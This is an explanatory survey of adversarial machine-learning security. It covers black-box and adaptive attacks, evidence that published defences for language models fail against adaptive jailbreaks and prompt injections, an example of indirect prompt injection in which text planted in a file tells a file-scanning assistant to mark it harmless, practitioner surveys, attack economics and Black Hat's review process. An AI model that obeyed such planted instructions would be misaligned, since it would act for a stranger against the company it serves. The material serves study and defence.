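The attacker's knowledge affects the outcome only between 0.38 and 0.63. Below 0.38, no attacker can get this file through, and above 0.63, even an attacker using the flawed substitute can.

### Queries and substitutes against neural networks

In the invented detector, the first feature has the same effect on every file. In a neural network, a feature's effect depends on the rest of the input, so an attacker can't learn what to change from five queries. An attacker who sees scores can still estimate the slope at one point by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores before and after. They then move the input a small step in the direction that lowers the score and estimate the slope again. Estimating the slope separately for every number in the input would be very slow, since a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000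 of them. Practical attacks therefore change many numbers at once in random directions and keep the changes that lower the score.

If the network returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it along the boundary between labels towards the input they want to use. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent query attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

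Transfer attacks use a substitute model, as the fourth attacker did. They work because models trained for the same task often have similar decision boundaries, even if their designs differ. An attacker can improve the odds by training several substitutes and looking for a change that fools all of them, since that change is less likely to depend on a mistake peculiar to one model. Hybrid attacks use a substitute to find promising changes and correct them by querying the real model.

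An attacker with plenty of queries can also turn a black-box attack into something close to a white-box one, so it makes little sense to treat "black-box" as a permanent description of that attacker. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a face recogniser trained on pictures of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from the recogniser's outputs, but it needed about 20,600 queries for one person and would have needed around 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to build a close copy of the recogniser, then reconstructed the faces from the copy. The results looked the same as those from the original.

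The term "black-box" also covers attackers with very different access and knowledge. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, and whether each answer contains only a label, the scores of the top few labels or every score. They also considered how closely the attacker's own data resembles the training data, and whether there is enough of it to train a good substitute model. Black-box attackers include someone writing malware to evade a victim's unknown detector, who may have no queries at all, and someone who can query a model without limit because it runs on their own machine, inside an encrypted enclave (hardware that hides the model's parameters).

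Researchers have studied some of these situations more than others. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for an attacker who sees just the model's top scores, although many commercial services return only those scores. They found no attacks designed for an attacker who has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, though they consider this the most realistic case.

They then built their own attack for the top-score setting and allowed it 100,000 queries per image. It easily beat the existing one, but an attack that used only the label usually did better than both. Since extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, the methods for using the score must still be poor. A low success rate in a neglected setting may therefore reflect the weakness of the available attacks more than the safety of the model.

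### Why defences are tested against attackers who know them

Suppose the company rounds its detector's scores to whole numbers. The attacker's file gets a 2. Changing any feature by 0.01 leaves the score at 2, so an attacker who measures slopes with small steps finds no slope and gives up. The defence looks perfect in a test with that attack. But the weights haven't changed, and an e of 0.4 still gets the file through. An attacker who knows about the rounding takes larger steps or finds the points where the rounded score changes.

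Many defences for neural networks had a similar fault. They hid or distorted the gradients that attackers were using but left the model as easy to fool as before. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found ways round all seven.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence has been completely specified. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defence and do anything the threat model allows. If the designers then alter the defence, they need a new adaptive attack to test the new version, because they made the changes already knowing the old attack.

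The same paper recommends counting the best attack for each input separately. Suppose that one attack fools a model on 50 of 100 images and a second fools it on the other 50. Reported separately, each leaves the model right half the time. An attacker who can choose between them fools it every time. In symbols, if f is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, an evaluation should report

meanₓ minₐ f(a(x)) rather than minₐ meanₓ f(a(x))

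where a ranges over the attacks and x over the images. Here the first figure is 0 and the second is 0.5.

The reason for assuming an informed attacker long predates machine learning. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, products can be bought and taken apart, and a defender can replace a stolen key more easily than a whole system. An evaluation that relies on the attacker's ignorance may therefore soon become inaccurate.

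Even researchers who accept this principle find it hard to apply to their own defences, and they may not be the best people to imagine how those defences fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

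An attacker can know the defence without knowing the model. The attacker in the rounding example could have learned about the rounding from a sales brochure and still know nothing about w. Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks in their definition of white-box, which hides this possibility. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) separates the two kinds of knowledge by testing nine defences against black-box attackers who adapt to them. It examines whether a defence that fails against a white-box attacker might still be useful against a weaker one. That is a reasonable question for a company whose model really is secret, as long as the company also considers how quickly queries could reveal the model.

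Another approach is to seek a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. For the invented detector, simple arithmetic shows that no change of less than 0.38 per feature can get the attacker's file through. Certified defences try to prove a similar bound for neural networks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the distances they guarantee are typically smaller than changes that people can't see, and calculating them takes a lot of computation. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks generated during its own training, remains effective in adaptive tests but scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other threat models.

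### The Attacker Moves Second

Researchers working on language models at first forgot much of this. Designers often tested a defence on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks or injected instructions, which is like testing a spam filter only on last year's spam. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to them. The defences work by adding wording to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, using a separate filter, or relying on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

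The researchers defined three levels of attacker access: the whole model, its answers with scores, or its answers alone. For each defence, they followed the original evaluation as far as possible, chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed and gave it a large amount of computing power. They checked the successes by hand because automatic graders can be fooled. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences.

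The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. Two defences that add wording to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96% with adaptive attacks. The most resistant filter still failed 71% of the time. On a selected subset of the tests, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

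Tests of a defence called MELON isolate how much attackers gain from knowing the defence. MELON compares two runs of the model and relies on the attacker not knowing what happens in the second. Attackers with full knowledge of MELON succeeded 95% of the time, and those with no explicit knowledge of it still succeeded 76% of the time, so secrecy helped, but not nearly enough to rely on.

These percentages can't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different tasks. Nor do they measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and they argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it fails after a day on a cluster of commercial processors. They still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters stop careless attackers. In the human result, "all" means that at least one of several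 hundred people found a way in. That is the right measure for a public product, which anyone can attack, but it exaggerates the danger from any one person.

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote four of the studies that broke published defences. They broke ten detection methods in 2017, seven defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and most of a set of twelve in 2025. Much of the record of broken defences therefore comes from a small group of unusually skilled attackers. This is less of a concern than it would be if the results were matters of opinion, because anyone with the defended model can check whether an attack works.

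### The same categories for generative AI

Suppose the company replaces its linear detector with an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the text in each incoming file, looks up suspicious names on the web and can move files into quarantine. For such systems, Vassilev and colleagues reduce the list of attacker capabilities to four. They keep query access, training data control and model control, and add resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it works.

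An employee who types a prompt has query access. As with the detector, how much they learn depends on the service. Some services return only text, while others also return the probability of each piece of text and let the user adjust how random the output is.

Whoever writes an incoming file or owns a web page that the assistant looks up has resource control. In the older taxonomy, both this person and the member of staff would have controlled the testing data. It makes sense to separate them now because the member of staff is the assistant's user, while the other person is a stranger whose text the assistant reads.

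Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular use, gives attackers another way to influence the model. If the company fine-tunes the assistant on files that customers have reported, any customer can supply some of its training data. The original training has the same weakness on a larger scale. Publishers of large data sets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content.

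A model's weights, the numbers it has learned, are another example of why changing and knowing need separate names. When a developer publishes the weights, everyone gets full knowledge of the model and control of a copy, including attackers who want to rehearse against it. An attacker can fine-tune that copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests, but this doesn't change the company's assistant. To harm the company by altering the weights, the attacker has to persuade it to install the altered version.

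The taxonomy doesn't list connected tools as a separate capability. When a model reads the results of a web search or database lookup, whoever controls that text has resource control. The tools also determine how much damage a successful attack can do. An assistant that follows the wrong instruction might release every file in quarantine, whereas a mistake by the old detector let one file through.

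### Why an indirect prompt injection needs so little

The stranger from the beginning of this section had the worst position of the four attackers. They couldn't query the detector, had to rely on a substitute, and needed to change each feature by more than 0.63. The same stranger can attack the assistant by writing a sentence in the file that tells it to mark the file as harmless.

A stranger can attack a company's AI assistant without an account on the company's system by putting text where the assistant will fetch it during its normal work. The assistant then acts on the text with the permissions the company gave it, so the stranger needs none. Researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly at Black Hat with commercial assistants.

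The attack also requires no knowledge of the weights. With the linear detector, lowering the first feature helped the attacker and lowering the second hurt, and the attacker could learn which was which only from the weights or the detector's answers. An instruction in English, however, has roughly the same meaning for every model that has learned to follow instructions. Nothing in the model's design reliably marks its owner's text as a command and the stranger's as data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

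A first attempt may fail because the developer has trained the model to ignore instructions in documents, or because a filter catches the sentence. Knowledge of the target then becomes useful again, as the difference between 76% and 95% for MELON suggests. An attacker may be able to get some of it easily by opening an account with the company that supplies the underlying model and testing different wordings there, without touching the victim's system.

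Defenders can't count on keeping such text out or on the model ignoring it, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Defenders could use several models with different permissions, or let a model deal with untrusted sources only through a narrow interface. In the example, the model that reads the files might be allowed to answer only "harmless" or "suspicious", while a separate program that never sees the text moves the files. The stranger's sentence could still get that one file through, as evading the old detector would have, but it could no longer empty the quarantine.

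## How far the assumed attackers match deployed systems

Researchers decide how much access and knowledge to give an imagined attacker, and for years they knew little about how much real systems allow. An attack that needs 1,000 queries, for example, does not threaten a company that lets nobody query its model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) reports a survey from April to July 2023 that asked 271 people who work with machine-learning models what outsiders could access in one of their projects.

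### What outsiders could reach in 2023

The questionnaire asked about outsiders' access to the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the deployed model and its outputs. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of respondents, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but access nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs but not see the outputs.

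These percentages cover all 271 respondents, including 68 who skipped at least one of the four questions. Among the 203 who answered all four questions, about 44% let outsiders query the model and see its answers.

By combining the answers, Grosse and colleagues estimated how many projects met the basic conditions for each attack.

| Attack | What an outsider must reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
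| White-box evasion | The model's inputs and parameters | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The inputs, but not the parameters | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |

Every attack matched at least one real setting, but the conditions for white-box evasion held for only about 11 of the 271 people, compared with about 94 for black-box evasion.

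Some of these figures may be too low. The survey counted both clients and employees as insiders, so the 32.8% may leave out models that any paying customer can query, even though customers are obvious candidates to copy them. Respondents could also only report the access they knew about. The figure for poisoning may be too high, because the question didn't distinguish reading training data from changing it. Some of the 6.6% may just have published their data, which doesn't by itself let anyone alter the company's copy.

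Each respondent described a single project, so an internal prototype counts as much as a product with millions of users. Only about half the respondents had models in production, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe companies that handle their own models and data, and provide little evidence about companies that rent a language model.

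### Queries and training data

Researchers may also assume the right kind of access but too much of it. Grosse and colleagues used existing surveys of the literature to compare the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that published attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Respondents who allowed it | Black-box evasion papers that needed it | Model extraction papers that needed it |
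|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most evasion papers used a number in between. The mismatch that Grosse and colleagues describe is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. Together, these systems account for 24.1% of respondents. An attack that needed only a few dozen queries could reach 44.4% at most, so reducing the queries needed that far would not quite double the number of exposed systems.

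The criticism is stronger for poisoning. In a survey of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three altered more. Grosse and colleagues compared these shares with the share of training data that companies took from public sources such as the internet, where an outsider might tamper with it. Most companies took either none or a lot, and at most 10.7% of respondents were in the range that the papers usually studied. About a fifth skipped the question.

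Up to 30.3% of respondents took more than 30% of their data from public sources, so larger attacks appear possible. But one attacker is unlikely to control everything a company collects. If 30% of the training data comes from the web, altering 10% of the total means controlling a third of the web material. The old attack on SpamBayes, which needed 1% of the training messages, was more realistic in this respect than much of the later work.

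An attacker could tamper with public data before a company collects it, even if the company keeps the finished data set private. Of the respondents who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources.

An attacker can also leave the company's data alone and put a backdoor in a model that the company downloads. Almost half the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 12 studied this situation, so research and practice matched fairly well on this point.

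Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between respondents' security knowledge and outsiders' access to their data, models or outputs. They suggest that business models and applications may matter more. This seems likely, because a company that sells predictions has to let customers query its model, however much its staff know about attacks.

### What practitioners feared and what they had seen

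Companies may be exposed to an attack without worrying about it or ever experiencing it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all from Microsoft, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations about their worries. Of these organisations, 22 were in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, and the "almost 90%" that Anderson cited could come from either version.

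Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and ordinary malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Security staff often assumed that popular machine-learning software already resisted such attacks because large companies had released it.

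When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. (Each of the 28 organisations had one vote, but the published counts add up to 29.) The interviewers thought poisoning might rank so high because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. Adversarial examples, which had made the field famous, came close to the bottom. The question was about harm, not likelihood, so the ranking doesn't show that the organisations thought such attacks were rare.

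In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five people (3.6% of the sample) described attacks on the machine learning itself. Many of the other descriptions were vague, and several concerned data breaches or ordinary security problems, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

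Not all of the five were clear cases. Three concerned evasion, but two of these were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted were intentional. In the third, users sent spam to improve their strategy for finding jobs. The other two concerned poisoning. One report was too vague to interpret. In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. None of these descriptions mentions an optimisation procedure.

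The most common reason practitioners gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. For evasion, it was that attackers couldn't reach the inputs. The 2023 survey suggests that practitioners were often right about direct access to training data, though those who collected data from the web were perhaps too confident. The 2022 questionnaire also included a made-up attack, in which altered training data deletes a model. Respondents rated it below the real attacks on the whole, but some reported high concern about it, so ratings of concern are weak evidence of danger.

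*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and, in a separate study, tested teaching exercises on students at Carnegie Mellon University. Professionals with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but a machine learning background had no significant link with concern. This fits the 2022 survey, in which people who already knew about such attacks were more concerned about them.

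But 12 people are too few to settle the matter. The tests gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for the two measures of machine-learning background. After a standard correction for the six tests in the table, the security results would no longer be significant. The researchers also recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so the study reflects 2026 less well than its date suggests.

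None of these studies can show whether attacks are rare or merely go unnoticed. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle and were unusable.

### Three cases from outside the laboratory

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence in deployed systems and in a public contest. They presented the paper at a conference in February 2023. The team of six included staff of Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, which gave them access to information that academics rarely see. Hyrum Anderson had already complained about the divide between research and practice.

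The first case is Facebook's defence against spam. In a typical research paper, a single classifier reads a post, and the attacker immediately learns whether the post got through. At Facebook, a post must pass four layers. One looks for scripts and bots, the next for fake or stolen accounts, and another for behaviour that differs from that of normal users. Only the last layer examines the content, and this is where the deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are most useful.

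A query attack like the one described in the previous section would probably fail at the first layer, because it sends many similar posts in a short time. A blocked spammer doesn't know which layer was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait, so the same post can bring different responses. This makes it hard for the spammer to infer the classifier's decision, let alone its score. The system may still be beatable, but a successful attack on the content classifier alone is weak evidence that spam would get onto Facebook.

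The second case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, websites that imitate a known company to steal passwords. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two researchers examined about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the rest looked unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

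The attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, sometimes several at once. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On some pages, they misspelled words such as "password". Phishers have used similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers had little reason to compute gradients when such methods worked.

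Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't tell from a finished page whether a blurred logo came from a guess or from an optimisation program. Their answer in the conference slides is "We cannot prove it (yet)". They also looked only at pages that confused the detector. A gradient attack that pushes the score as low as possible, as Biggio's did, might make the detector confident that a page is harmless, so the page would never reach the analysts. The case shows that crude evasion happens and often causes trouble, but it can't rule out sophisticated evasion.

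The third case is a contest held in August and September 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a score for each submission. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by who had used the fewest queries.

| Rank | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 343 |
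| 3 | 608 |
| 4 | 9,982 |

The contest's winners used the fewest queries, which is the usual academic measure of an attack's effort. But the winning team had two people and finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had planned a standard attack that copies the model through many queries, but when they saw how few the leader was using, they relied instead on detailed knowledge of web pages. The fourth team made far more queries but apparently automated most of the work. Ranking attacks by query count can therefore put them in the wrong order of effort, although the contest doesn't show the total effort behind any of them because nobody recorded the hours each team worked.

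### What the research papers measured

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed papers from the four leading academic security conferences between 2019 and 2021 to see whether research took such costs into account. Of the 1,549 papers, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning. Image data was used in the evaluations of 63% of the papers, while only 5% of the papers dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems, and 27% never mentioned economics. Only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered expenses but not people's time.

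The reviewers stress that each paper may be sound on its own. Studying neural networks on images is a reasonable choice for one research group, but when most groups make it, little research covers the tabular data and older algorithms that many companies use. The 2023 survey found a similar bias. More than half of its respondents worked with between 10 and 1,000 features per input, far fewer than the number of pixels in a typical photo.

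The review covers four venues over three years, before the rise of chatbots, so it doesn't show what researchers study now. Apruzzese and colleagues also found encouraging exceptions, including an attack on network traffic in which the attacker must alter packets without knowing what will follow them, and attacks on speech recognition that relied on knowledge of sound.

### Why a rational attacker may choose the worse method

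Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs. The defender first estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost them. The defender then multiplies that likelihood by the damage to get the risk, and compares the risk with the price of a countermeasure.

Some invented figures show how this can change the ranking of two attacks. Suppose that a successful attack is worth 1,000 to the attacker. A sophisticated method works 90% of the time and costs 600. A crude one works 40% of the time and costs 20. The expected profits are

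sophisticated: 0.9 × 1,000 − 600 = 300
crude: 0.4 × 1,000 − 20 = 380

A rational attacker picks the crude method, even though it fails more than half the time. A researcher who compares only success rates would expect the attacker to pick the other method.

Fairly small changes to these figures reverse the result. The sophisticated method becomes the better choice if it costs less than 520, if success is worth more than 1,160, or if the defender gets better at stopping crude attacks and their success rate falls below 32%. A company that fixes its simplest problems may therefore give attackers a reason to use the methods it had ignored.

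It also matters whether the attacker has to pay the 600 every time. Suppose that 580 goes on writing a program and only 20 on each use. Against two targets, the average profit per target is

0.9 × 1,000 − 580 / 2 − 20 = 590

which is well above 380. With a reusable program, then, the argument for crude attacks can collapse at the second victim. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a point that partly restores it, in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said that the optimisation is the cheap part of an adversarial example. The expensive part is building a tool whose attacks are varied enough to have no obvious mark in common, since otherwise the defender can learn to recognise all of them from the first few.

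### When a robust model is worth its price

Defenders have to make a similar calculation, because a robust model, one trained to resist altered inputs, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary ones. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) work out when the robustness is worth the extra mistakes.

Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else, and that all errors cost the same. The two error rates are then

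ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA
robust model: 1 − A + z

so the robust model is better only if z is less than pA. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. It can give up less than one percentage point. Raff and colleagues add that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and conclude that most companies shouldn't build one. They prefer measures outside the model, such as cryptographic signatures to protect training data from tampering.

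The conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the robust model in the example is worth using even at 86.3% accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept this and give the example of loans. An attacker who obtains a fraudulent loan moves the money out of reach, while an honest borrower who received a loan by mistake may give it back. The share of attacks matters just as much, and it may be tiny for a factory's internal model and very large for a spam filter.

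Raff now works for the security company CrowdStrike, though he did the work at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* first circulated in June 2023, so it is a less recent response than its publication date suggests.

### Why researchers still assume the worst

The resources an attack requires help predict whether it will happen, but they don't show whether a defence works. If nobody has attacked a company's detector with gradients, its record can't show whether it would resist such an attack, so researchers have to try one to find out. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends that designers defend against future attacks as well as existing ones. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that researchers may reasonably assume attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to companies and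 researchers treating the results as a list of priorities.

Attack costs also fall once a method is published, because other attackers can read the paper instead of inventing the method themselves. About half the papers in the review came with source code. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed several free toolkits for testing models against known attacks, which attackers can also use. In the invented example, a published program that cut the cost of the sophisticated method from 600 to 500 would change the attacker's choice.

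Access can change too. A company that now allows 50 queries may remove the limit after launching a new product. Grosse and colleagues criticize unrealistic assumptions, but they also warn against basing a security assessment on a setting that is easy to change.

Researchers still disagree about how practical gradient attacks are. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes them as impractical against systems that look for intruders in network traffic, because outsiders can't see or query the model and the features constrain one another. An attacker is more likely to make simple changes blindly. The paper therefore argues against resource-intensive defences, citing Apruzzese's observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. The argument about access is convincing for these systems, but the lack of evidence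 carries less weight because gradient attacks are hard to recognise afterwards.

The main attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to find promising changes to a file, then tries many of them. The paper acknowledges that criminals may not work this way and proposes a similar attacker who picks changes at random and keeps the best. This attacker doesn't need gradients but still has to find out how the model responds to each change. A detector that returned no results would hinder both attackers, so a realistic attacker is better described as lacking feedback than as lacking gradients.

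Apruzzese and colleagues also defend research on defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because they consider these attackers the more likely threat. A company may reasonably install such a defence if it is cheap and stops the tricks phishers use every day.

### What language models have changed

The 2020 interviews and the 2022 survey predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the larger survey excluded people who worked only with tools like it. The larger survey's questions also suit language models poorly. For example, a company could truthfully say that outsiders can't query its email assistant, even though they can practise attacks on the underlying model through its supplier.

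The survey had no separate question about who controls the documents or web pages that a model reads while it works. The closest equivalent is the 7.4% of respondents who let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs. Such limited access makes it hard to attack a classifier, but it can be enough for indirect prompt injection. The share of companies that allow it may well have grown as they connected assistants to e-mail and the web, but these surveys didn't measure that.

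Language models also change the cost argument. Writing an instruction in English takes little money or mathematics, and the participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition showed how well handmade attacks can work. If the crude method's success rate in the invented example rises from 40% to 70%, its profit becomes 680, and the sophisticated method has to cost less than 220 to be more profitable.

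Taking over an agent can be worth far more to an attacker than getting a spam message through a filter. If the crude method succeeds 70% of the time and the sophisticated one still costs 600, the sophisticated one is the better choice when success is worth more than 2,900. Attackers may therefore write simple instructions for most targets and save sophisticated methods for agents with valuable permissions.

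## How Black Hat chooses and presents research

Only a fifth of the academic papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real machine-learning systems. Practitioners who want to know whether an attack works on a product they run may learn more from a security conference such as Black Hat USA, one of the best known.

Black Hat says its conference series began in 1997. The series now belongs to Informa, a company that runs trade events and publishes research. The main conference is in Las Vegas and ran from 1 to 6 August in 2026. Black Hat also scheduled conferences in London, Riyadh and Bengaluru that year. Black Hat (2025) counted 20,000 verified in-person attendees in Las Vegas in 2025, and Black Hat (2024) reported slightly more than 20,000 the year before, plus 1,700 people who registered for online access. These figures overstate the audience for research because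 some visitors buy a separate pass for the exhibition hall.

### What the board selects and what companies pay for

"A talk at Black Hat" can mean several things, and only some of them involve the review board.

| Format | Size in 2026 | How the content gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Over 100 research talks | The review board selects them |
| Trainings | Over 100 courses | A separate board reviews them, at least in Europe |
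| Arsenal | 89 tool demonstrations and 20 labs | Authors of tools answer a separate call |
| Sponsored sessions | Over 120 | Companies pay |
| Business Hall | More than 400 exhibitors | Mostly companies showing products |
| AI Summit | One day | It has its own advisory board and sells sponsorship |

Black Hat (2025) described that year's 110 briefings as "hand selected by the Black Hat Review Board". Sponsored sessions outnumbered them, and a company that bought one can truthfully advertise that its staff spoke at Black Hat. For its December 2026 event in London, by contrast, Black Hat announced over 40 briefings and 25 "Sponsored Insights".

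Arsenal is for people who have written a tool. Help Net Security's *Photos* (2026) describes them standing behind laptops at stations around a room, showing what their tools do. Everything on display is open source, and visitors can download nearly all of it straight away, so a sceptic can try to repeat a demonstration. According to Black Hat's *The Business Hall*, Arsenal shares the exhibition hall with companies selling products. The hall also has stages for 50-minute sessions, which a visitor could easily mistake for briefings.

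Talks at the AI Summit do not go through the selection for Black Hat's briefings, though the summit is easy to confuse with the briefings on AI. It belongs to a separate series of events that works in partnership with Black Hat. The AI Summit (2026) announced its third annual edition for 4 August, the day before the briefings began, and offered sponsors the chance to present their products to "a captivated audience of decision-makers". Black Hat's *Call for Sessions* shows that the summits also take proposals, so some of their speakers may well have been chosen on merit.

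In *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), the security company Semgrep compared the programmes of Black Hat, BSidesLV and DEF CON, a much larger hacker conference held in Las Vegas the same week. It reported that the language of sponsored sessions leaned strongly towards defence, while Black Hat as a whole leaned towards attack. Semgrep suggests that some vendors like research to show things breaking so that they can sell the fix. Semgrep sells security products and sponsored all three events, so it knows the business well but isn't a neutral observer.

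A company whose researchers present at Black Hat can also be one of its partners. Wiz, whose researchers gave the 2024 briefing on breaking into AI hosting services, was a partner in 2026, as were Google and Cisco. A speaker the board chose for good research may therefore work for a company with something to sell, though this is not evidence that sponsors can buy briefings.

### From proposal to stage

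Black Hat has renamed its call for papers the "call for briefings", which is more accurate because applicants don't have to write a paper. Its guide for the 2026 European event covers each field of the application. The American event has its own call, so details may differ.

An applicant first chooses a track, or subject area, and a talk length of 30 or 40 minutes. They then write an abstract of 75 to 300 words that gives the problem, the approach, the findings and why they matter. They also list three takeaways for the audience, such as a technique to use or an assumption to test. If the board accepts the talk, Black Hat publishes the abstract and the takeaways.

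The rest of the proposal is for the board. Applicants supply a detailed outline with the main results, and explain what real-world problem the work solves and how the work differs from earlier research. If any of the material has appeared before, they must link to it and estimate what percentage is new. They must also disclose plans to publish the work elsewhere before the conference.

Applicants also describe their speaking experience and link to a video of an earlier talk or, if they have none, a short technical walkthrough. If their employer sells anything related to the topic, they must say so and explain how they will keep the talk neutral. At most two people can present a briefing, though Black Hat will list other contributors on its website. Black Hat bans text written by a language model, but applicants may use one to edit their own writing or help review earlier work.

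Applicants may include a white paper, but it can't make up for an incomplete proposal. The submission system accepts attachments only as plain text and may reject a submission that contains source code, so applicants have to link to any code they want the board to see. The required material therefore lets the board judge whether a result would be new and useful, but not rerun the experiment.

The review board member responsible for the Human Factors track explains some of the board's preferences in *Blackhat and Human Factors*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The board prefers fully original work but will consider a new talk on existing work if the speaker has designed it for Black Hat's audience. For 2026 it added a track called "Unsure" for researchers who don't know where their work belongs, and the track leads sort those proposals.

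Black Hat has a track for AI, machine learning and data science, but other tracks also include AI research. In 2025 the Human Factors track began to invite original work on generative AI that manipulates or influences people, though it excludes simple ploys such as voice cloning or a deepfake video. Research on a phishing bot could fit there because the bot's victim is a person, but research on attacking a malware classifier would not.

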